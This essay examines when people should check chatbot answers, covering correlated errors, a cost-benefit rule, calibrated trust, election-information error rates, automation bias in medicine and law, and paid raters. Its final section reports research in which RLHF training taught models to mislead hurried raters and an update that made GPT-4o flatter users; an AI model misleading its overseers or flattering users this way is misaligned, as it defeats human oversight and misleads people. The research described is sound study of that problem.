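Suppose two systems each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second system will also be wrong on only about 10 of the 100 questions the first one missed. If a user accepts an answer only when both systems agree, about 99% of the answers she accepts will be right, compared with 90% when she uses one system. But if the second system repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the two will agree on 50 wrong answers, and only about 94% of the answers she accepts will be right.

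When two equally good systems disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. If their errors are independent, the second system will be wrong on about 90 of the 900 questions that the first one answered correctly, so it disputes as many right answers as wrong ones. The disagreement is useful only if it makes the user look for better evidence.

Two systems are likely to make the same errors when they draw on the same web pages, as in the Venezuela example, or when both tend to miss a detail in the question.

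Yazan and colleagues recommend checking with other AI tools because people who opened more AI sources were more accurate overall. This is only weak support, because the benefit appeared when the original chatbot was right but was too small to distinguish from chance when the chatbot was wrong. Checking with a second AI may therefore have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them spot wrong ones.

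Participants who generally consulted more AI systems were more accurate, but participants did no better on questions where they consulted more systems than they usually did. If consulting a second AI corrected people's answers, they should have been more accurate on those questions. Perhaps people who like to consult several AI systems are also better at questions like these. The researchers did not record what the other systems answered, so they can't say how often those systems repeated the mistake.

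Researchers can judge AI as a checker more directly by giving it claims that people have already checked. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a study in which DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 language models more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given each claim. Using only what they had learned in training, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Extra reasoning hardly helped, and web search helped only some models.

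The test marked a model down for calling a mostly true claim true, so the low scores don't mean that the models usually confused truth with falsehood. Newer models may also do better. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The articles explain the ratings, so this was close to giving the models the answers. But it shows that they could use good evidence when they had it and that their main difficulty was finding it. A user therefore gains more from a second AI that has found a reliable source than from one that merely agrees.

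Even an imperfect AI checker can help people who would do worse alone. Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot assisted them. This average does not show what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

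In an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024), which Yazan and colleagues cite, people verified claims faster with a chatbot's help than by reading passages from Wikipedia, and about as accurately overall. But when the chatbot's explanation was wrong, they became less accurate, just as people do when they rely on a chatbot for the original answer and that answer is wrong.

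## When is it reasonable not to check?

Most chatbot answers to everyday questions are right. Checking them takes time and, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, does not always make people more accurate. Accepting an answer unchecked may therefore be sensible, as even Shaw and Nave acknowledge.

### Weighing the cost of a check

A check is worth making when its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

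e × d × L > c

Here e is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, L is the loss the user would avoid by finding it, and c is the time, effort or money that checking takes.

Suppose a wrong answer about tax would cost a saver £200, and checking would reveal 60% of mistakes but take time she values at £3. If the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, checking is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × £200 = £6 on average, so she should check. At a 1% chance, checking is worth only £1.20, which doesn't justify the time. The benefit of checking equals the value of her time when the chance of a wrong answer is 2.5%.

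A check that rarely reveals mistakes can be pointless even when a mistake would be expensive. Suppose the saver would lose £2,000 if the answer were wrong, and there is a 5% chance that it is, but she can only check it against a technical document she barely understands. If that would reveal one mistake in 50, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.02 × £2,000 = £2, which is still less than £3. She would do better to pay £50 for an accountant who would spot nine mistakes in ten, because that check is worth £90.

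The rule leaves out the harm checking can do. Aslett and colleagues found that searching online led some people to abandon a correct judgement. If checking had a 2% chance of leading the saver to reject a right answer, and that mistake also cost her £200, checking would lose her £3.80 on average in the 5% case. The net benefit would fall from £6 to £2.20, so the check would no longer be worth £3.

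### Calibrated trust

To use the rule, a person needs some idea of how likely the answer is to be wrong. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted its automated navigation too much and did not step in when it malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators trusted too little and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

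Trust can match a machine's average performance and still be a poor guide to particular cases. Lee and See add two more requirements. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability, so that a big drop in reliability produces a big drop in trust. Specificity is how far trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole. A chatbot user with specific trust might accept a synonym without checking but doubt a tax threshold, especially just after a government budget.

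Suppose the saver gets 100 answers, of which 80 have a 1% chance of being wrong and 20 have a 21% chance. If she knows only that the average is 5%, she should check everything, which costs £300 and saves £600 on average, for a gain of £300. If she can tell which 20 answers are risky and checks only those, she spends £60 and saves £504 on average, for a gain of £444, which is £144 more.

A trusting person can still be careful. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. They suggest that highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, but say this needs more research.

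### Can people tell from the text?

Many people say they check an answer only when it sounds wrong. This works if wrong answers sound different from right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell the difference. They showed 301 Americans answers and explanations from three language models and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Two of the models had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the third had answered trivia questions.

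The researchers also calculated each model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer being right, which chatbot users normally don't see. They compared this with people's estimates by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

| | Model's confidence | People reading the explanation |
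|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions.

Longer explanations made people trust answers more without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34. People scored 0.54 at telling right from wrong with the long explanations, compared with 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that could be due to chance. They did sensibly trust an answer less when it began with an admission of doubt.

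The models are old, and the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so wrong answers were common. Few participants knew much about the exam subjects. When they overruled the model on these questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. People would probably do better on subjects they know. But people often ask chatbots about unfamiliar subjects, and for those, checking the answers that sound wrong is only a little better than checking at random.

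Showing users the model's confidence would help, but only to a limited extent. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a scenario in which a model's confidence is accurate on average. Cutting that model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would also discard more than half of its right answers.

### Taking someone's word for it

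People have always had to decide when to believe each other without checking. Philosophers call what one person tells another testimony, and they disagree about what entitles the listener to believe it.

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that experience is the only reason to believe a witness. On his view, people should believe a new report to the degree that similar reports have matched the facts. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), pointed out that children believe what adults tell them before they have any such experience. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe others, and that experience later makes them less ready to believe.

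Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, attacks a modern version of Reid's view, on which a listener may assume that any speaker is trustworthy unless there is a special reason for doubt. She calls this "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She concedes that nobody could confirm everything they have learned from others, because children have to trust adults to learn a language. But in her view, adults need only enough evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement, and they can get it from what they know of the speaker's character, circumstances and track record.

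Fricker argues that a listener has to monitor speakers for signs that they are lying or mistaken, but does not have to look up what they say. Critics reply that people are so bad at reading these signs that monitoring is hardly more reliable than blind trust.

The psychologist Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some assess whether the speaker is competent and honest, and others assess whether the message fits with what the listener already believes. These mostly run in the background, much as pedestrians on a crowded street notice someone about to walk into them without studying everyone who passes.

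Much of this vigilance is poorly suited to chatbots. A friend who is guessing may hesitate, and a salesman has an obvious motive to exaggerate. A chatbot can give right and wrong answers in the same fluent style, and a user who knows little about the subject has few beliefs to compare them with. If people lacked their usual warning signs, we would expect low scores like those in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

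### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines testimony as a speaker's assertion of a declarative sentence to a hearer or an audience. A chatbot's answer counts as testimony under this definition only if chatbots can make assertions, and many philosophers think assertion requires beliefs and intentions.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, respond to this problem by proposing that chatbots make "proto-assertions", a category they base on how the ability to assert develops. They reject two other solutions, which treat the chatbot as asserting things on someone else's behalf or its output as a kind of fiction. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that the lack of intentions may not matter much to the listener. For example, a traveller can learn her gate from an airport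 loudspeaker whether a person or a computer makes the announcement.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes a less generous view. Developers train language models on human writing, including a great deal of testimony, but no speaker takes responsibility for a chatbot's answer. On this view, a model's answers deserve belief only if its training has preserved the corrections people make to each other's claims, and not just their way of talking.

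Whether chatbots are inclined to tell the truth matters more on Reid's view than on Fricker's. Reid argued that we can trust strangers because people are naturally inclined to tell the truth. If chatbots have no such inclination, his argument gives no reason to trust them by default, and a user would need evidence that they are reliable, as she would for a thermometer. Fricker asks for evidence even when the speaker is human. On either view, the best reason to accept a chatbot's answer without checking is a good record on questions of the same kind.

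### When deferring costs little

For some questions, that record is good. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, studied British voters for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In a survey just after the July 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research politics or current affairs, which the researchers estimate was up to 13% of eligible voters.

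The researchers then asked 1,147 people how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell by nearly the same amount in both groups. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on their research and search engine users about 20. In further trials, telling the chatbot to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing views made no detectable difference.

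The finding that chatbot users learned nearly the same amount as search users is imprecise. The effect of doing research was .26 on the study's scale, and the estimated advantage of chatbots over search was .02, with a 95% interval from −.09 to .13. The results are therefore compatible with chatbot users having learned anywhere from about a third less to about 50% more than search users.

*AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports a similar result from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned about as much as people who used Google, and more than people with no help.

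These studies show that people lost little on average by asking a chatbot instead of using a search engine. They did not measure checking, so they don't show whether people would have gained by checking the chatbot's answers. But the comparison is useful because many people would otherwise search. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the political scientist Yamil Velez points out that most voters won't spend hours researching candidates at a county clerk's office. He says that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that AI tools are becoming more accurate.

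The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of the British study, concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated, and also says that checking other sources is "always advisable" where possible. That advice is too strict under the decision rule, because checking can take more effort than it is worth when mistakes are rare or do little harm.

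### How error rates vary by subject

Few people could learn a chatbot's error rate from their own experience, so most have to depend on published tests. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.5% for some kind of question, a user would have to check about 120 answers of that kind without finding a mistake, and every check would have to be correct.

Several tests before the American midterm elections of November 2026 found high error rates for questions about voting. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*) asked six AI models about voting in ten states. Of the answers to ordinary questions in English, 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. The researchers classed only the 12% that were outdated or wrong as likely to mislead voters in a way that matters. That figure may be too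 low, because they define incomplete answers to include some that could cause a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

Answer quality varied widely by model and language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English, compared with 61% for Muse Spark. Across all six models, the rate was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

The type of question mattered too. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines or voting by noncitizens, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time in English. The models had more trouble with routine facts such as deadlines than with political controversies, though a user might expect the opposite. This helps explain why the British voters did well, since they researched well-known controversies and not local procedures.

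McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a later test. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to a summary of the story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had found comparable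 results on the web version.

The table adds two more tests. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes one by the company Forum AI, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the other.

| Source | Subject | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in ten states | Incomplete, outdated or wrong | 29% |
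| Bot Mutiny, on the test for NPR's November story | Voting logistics | Outdated or wrong | 13.9% |
| Bloomberg Government | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| NPR | Foreign propaganda | False narrative not correctly debunked | About 25% |

The definitions differ too much for the table to rank subjects by difficulty. The testers also looked for hard cases. De la Fuente and colleagues, for example, chose states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute. They asked each question only once.

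Still, an error rate of a few percent is enough to justify checking a voting deadline. Suppose 5.9% of answers would mislead a voter and her state's election website would reveal nine in ten of those mistakes. If looking at the website takes two minutes, the check is worthwhile if she values her vote at more than about 38 minutes of her time. She may have to find the website herself, since ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to official state election websites less than half the time when the States United Democracy Center tested them.

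### When one error reaches many people

The decision rule counts only the costs and benefits to the person deciding. Suppose 10,000 savers ask a chatbot the same tax question and get the same answer, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. Checking costs £3 and would save each of them £1.20 on average, so it isn't worthwhile for any of them individually. But if the first saver checked, reported any mistake she found, and the company corrected it before the others asked, her check would be worth 10,000 × £1.20 = £12,000, with nearly all of the benefit going to other people.

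Even a saver who finds a mistake has little reason to report it, because she already has the right figure and reporting the wrong one would take more time and gain her nothing. If everyone reasons this way, the chatbot can go on giving the same wrong answer. The £12,000 is an upper limit, since chatbots sometimes answer the same question differently and companies may ignore reports. But even a hundredth of it, £120, is far more than £3.

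A shared mistake also concentrates the harm. If the 10,000 savers had asked 10,000 different accountants, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 100 savers would have lost £200 each. With one chatbot, there is a 1% chance that all of them lose £200, or £2 million in total, and a 99% chance that nobody loses anything. The average total loss is £20,000 in both cases. But in an election, a wrong deadline that reached thousands of voters in one district could change the result, while the same number of mistakes scattered across the country probably would not.

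Smaller mistakes may do harm by accumulating. The AI Democracy Projects (2024), which tested earlier models on election questions, warned that hundreds of partly correct and partly misleading answers could frustrate voters until they gave up.

Unreported errors can also make later checks less useful. If someone copies a chatbot's mistake onto a website, the next person who doubts the chatbot may find that page and take it as independent confirmation. In the decision rule, this lowers d for everyone, including people who are willing to check.

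Because checking an answer can benefit many people, it can make sense to pay a few people to do it on everyone's behalf. Researchers who publish tests of AI answers about voting already do some of this. A company can also have staff review answers before customers see them, although reviewers miss errors too.

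## Do professionals and paid raters catch more errors?

Pilots and medical students missed many of the errors made by older automated systems, despite their training. A company that pays staff to review AI answers may still expect them to do better than the shoppers and puzzle-solvers in the chatbot experiments, because professionals know their subject, have a duty to get it right and can lose money or a licence over a mistake. Newer evidence comes from doctors who were given deliberately wrong AI advice, lawyers who cited court cases that a chatbot had invented, and the people AI companies pay to rate their models' answers.

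### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms, which are breast X-rays, on a standard scale called BI-RADS that reflects how suspicious the image looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

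| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists graded more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced ones, but still fewer than half. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

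The fall from 80% to 20% is the difference between cases where the AI's suggestion was right and cases where it was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test how the radiologists would have done without AI, so the AI may have done less damage than the fall suggests. A radiologist could also reject the suggested grade and choose another wrong one, so the radiologists may have rejected more of the wrong suggestions than the table implies. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient was at risk.

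The same review describes a small eye-tracking experiment that did have a baseline. Ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. The readers made these omission errors in a test where the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of cases that the AI got wrong.

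Radiologists sometimes defer less to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms from 220 women that had already been marked by either a commercial AI system or one of five other radiologists. The second readers corrected 213 of the 446 wrong first readings, or 48%. After allowing for how often each kind of first reader was right, the odds that they would overturn a wrong reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or a machine.

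Most of this extra correction involved false alarms, which the AI raised more often than the radiologists did. The second readers had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy and its common mistakes, and had practised on ten cases. Their suspicion led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, so the closer scrutiny did not make up for the AI's extra false alarms.

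### Doctors with a chatbot

A radiologist judging a mammogram has the image in front of them, but a diagnosis suggested by a chatbot may be harder to check. Teaching doctors how chatbots go wrong might help.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and could also consult ordinary medical references. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

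The doctors whose ChatGPT recommendations contained errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The doctors given flawed recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered reasoning scores in those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

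The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct recommendations helping the other doctors. It also had no group without training. The training may have prevented some mistakes, but it did not prevent all of them.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a chatbot that is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 American doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors could have scored higher by deferring to it, but they had no easy way of knowing that. Goh and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, or asked the chatbot poor questions, but they did not test either explanation.

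When a doctor and an AI make the same mistake, the doctor would sometimes have made it without the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a simulation in which 13 Spanish family doctors interviewed virtual patients by voice. An AI assistant listened to each consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctor could see them in only some of the consultations.

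When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, it matched 55.8% of first diagnoses by doctors who could see it, compared with 38.8% by doctors who couldn't. The AI might therefore account for about 17 points of the agreement, but with so few doctors the difference could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was correct from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it could not use any reference works, though they normally would.

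### How much does experience protect?

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, compared how much professionals' skill and the AI's correctness mattered. If expertise were a reliable defence against AI errors, skill would matter more. The researchers showed 223 doctors and nurses photographs of wounds and asked whether moisture had softened the surrounding skin. Participants first judged photographs without AI, then with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong.

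Clinicians' odds of making the right decision were ten times as high when the AI's recommendation was correct as when it was wrong. The odds were 2.4 times as high for people who had done well without AI, 1.9 times as high for those with long experience and 1.4 times as high for those with a relevant qualification. Together, these three advantages multiplied the odds by about 6.5, so in this statistical model a clinician with all three and a wrong recommendation was less likely to be right than one with none and a correct recommendation. Neither trust in AI nor being a doctor rather than a nurse made a significant difference. In an earlier paper on the same task, Kücking (2024) concluded that non-specialists gain the most from such a system and are also the most easily misled by it.

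Pathologists seemed to resist wrong advice better. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 of them to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of only about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that earlier medical studies found. More experienced pathologists, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

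The 7% can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results, because it leaves out cases where the pathologist was wrong at first. The AI also influenced judgements it did not overturn, since its estimate counted for nearly as much in the final answer as the pathologist's own first estimate. Under time pressure, pathologists relied on the AI more. Wrong advice overturned their correct judgements no more often than without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

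A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), collected 45 studies of health professionals using AI. Ten of them compared how often experts and non-experts followed the AI's recommendations. Five found that experts followed them less, and five found no clear relationship. Experts who follow less advice may be rejecting good advice as well as bad, and only two studies in the review reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, which would leave out Dratsch's 27 radiologists and Rosbach's 28 pathologists.

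The ideal expert would reject more wrong advice while still accepting right advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* comes closest to showing that experts do this. Doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with suggestions from a made-up AI. On an index where a score above 1 means that the AI misled people towards wrong diagnoses, students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9. The experienced doctors were also less likely than the students to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

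Expertise helps little when the problem is new to everyone. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors, with an average of 13 years of experience, to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately.

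The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. Members of the public had made the same mistake in an earlier version of the experiment.

The labels looked accurate because the doctors followed them. At the rates the doctors gave the drug, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and about 48% of the others would have recovered, because fewer of the others received it. A doctor who compared only treated patients would have seen no difference between the groups. People in the experiment by Jones and colleagues learned to distrust a bad chatbot when they got feedback, but the chatbot's advice did not affect which answers were right. A doctor who acts on an AI's advice may never find out what would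 have happened otherwise.

### Doctors at work

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics. Results from a newer trial at two hospitals in western China look more reassuring. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. It asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests.

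The researchers then tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than guessing. They found no significant differences in the diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote.

The evidence is weaker than that because, if a chatbot usually suggests what the doctor would have written anyway, the doctor's diagnosis won't show whether it was copied. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in two-thirds of the cases the researchers compared. In most of the rest, the specialist had written no diagnosis, and outright disagreement was rare. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, and most of those who found the chatbot useful for making decisions particularly valued its diagnostic suggestions. The researchers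 didn't plant errors because the patients were real, so the trial can't show how many a specialist would have caught.

Large trials show that some AI systems help doctors on balance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the standard two radiologists. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. But these results are not evidence that the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

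Professional liability might make doctors more careful. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch thinks people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. He did not test this, and earlier experiments with students and pilots had mixed results. The law also gives doctors conflicting incentives. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a right one. The body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has now received the first ones that name AI as a possible factor, too recently to have changed much about how doctors work.

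Experts may also lose skill as they use AI. The review describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI that points out growths, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without the AI. The drop fits Bainbridge's argument about operators losing their skills, though other changes over those months could explain it.

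### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers can check what a chatbot tells them more easily than most professionals can. Court filings cite earlier cases to support their arguments, and anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists. Chatbots sometimes invent cases, including names, dates and quotations. A lawyer who cites one risks a fine, public embarrassment and professional discipline.

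Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented material of this kind. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025 and has grown since. Many entries involve people who represented themselves, but many others involve lawyers.

The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, came before a federal court in New York in 2023. A lawyer with some 30 years of experience had used ChatGPT for research and cited several cases that did not exist. He told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could make cases up. When he began to doubt one of the cases, he asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and it answered that it was. A colleague signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

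After that case made headlines around the world, lawyers could less plausibly claim ignorance. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used several AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who turned it into a brief without knowing that AI had been involved. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute for the court wrote that the brief had partly persuaded him until he looked up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

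In the first case, the lawyer checked by asking the same system that had produced the error. In the second, each lawyer could assume that someone else had done the checking. Neither failure had much to do with legal skill. Courts have made similar mistakes. In October 2025, two American federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft orders with serious errors, and that the orders had gone out without the usual review.

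The database can't show how often lawyers check, because it contains only the invented citations that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. Nobody knows how many lawyers filed AI-written citations without checking them and happened to be right, since a correct citation looks the same whether or not anyone looked it up. Five hundred failures would suggest widespread carelessness in 5,000 AI-assisted filings, but unusual diligence in five million. The cases do show that some professionals don't check even when checking is easy and the penalties are heavy. They don't rule out that penalties help, since lawyers' use of AI was growing quickly over the same period.

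### People paid to rate AI answers

AI companies pay people to compare or grade their models' answers, and train the models to produce answers that score well. These raters are a form of human oversight. Their mistakes matter more than an ordinary user's, because a rater who approves a wrong answer helps teach the model to give more answers like it.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers in a more or less assertive tone and asked paid raters to mark the errors. The raters were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. The researchers also found early signs that training on human ratings makes models sound more assertive, which would make their errors harder for raters to spot.

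Paid programmers also missed bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT, and it found more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. However, the model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

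Wen and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model learns from such ratings, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In their study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the model more convincing but no more accurate. After training, people approved wrong answers to questions about a long text 24 percentage points more often, and wrong computer programs 18 points more often. The researchers had not told the model to deceive anyone, but it had learned to produce what got approval, such as programs that passed the few tests a hurried reviewer was likely to run.

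The models in all three studies are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The underlying problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its tests before the release had suggested that users liked the new version. Some of its expert testers had noticed a problem that ordinary users' ratings didn't show, and said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

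AI companies have since hired more doctors, lawyers and programmers as raters. That should help with errors that only a specialist would recognise, but it will help less if the specialist has five minutes for an answer that would take an hour to check.

### Which errors experts catch

How much expertise helps seems to depend on what a check involves. Sossavi and colleagues sorted the AI's false alarms by type and found that the second readers had corrected 63% of those caused by large, harmless specks of calcium, 46% of those caused by tiny ones, and only 21% of those caused by harmless lumps. All the readers had the same training and could see the whole image.

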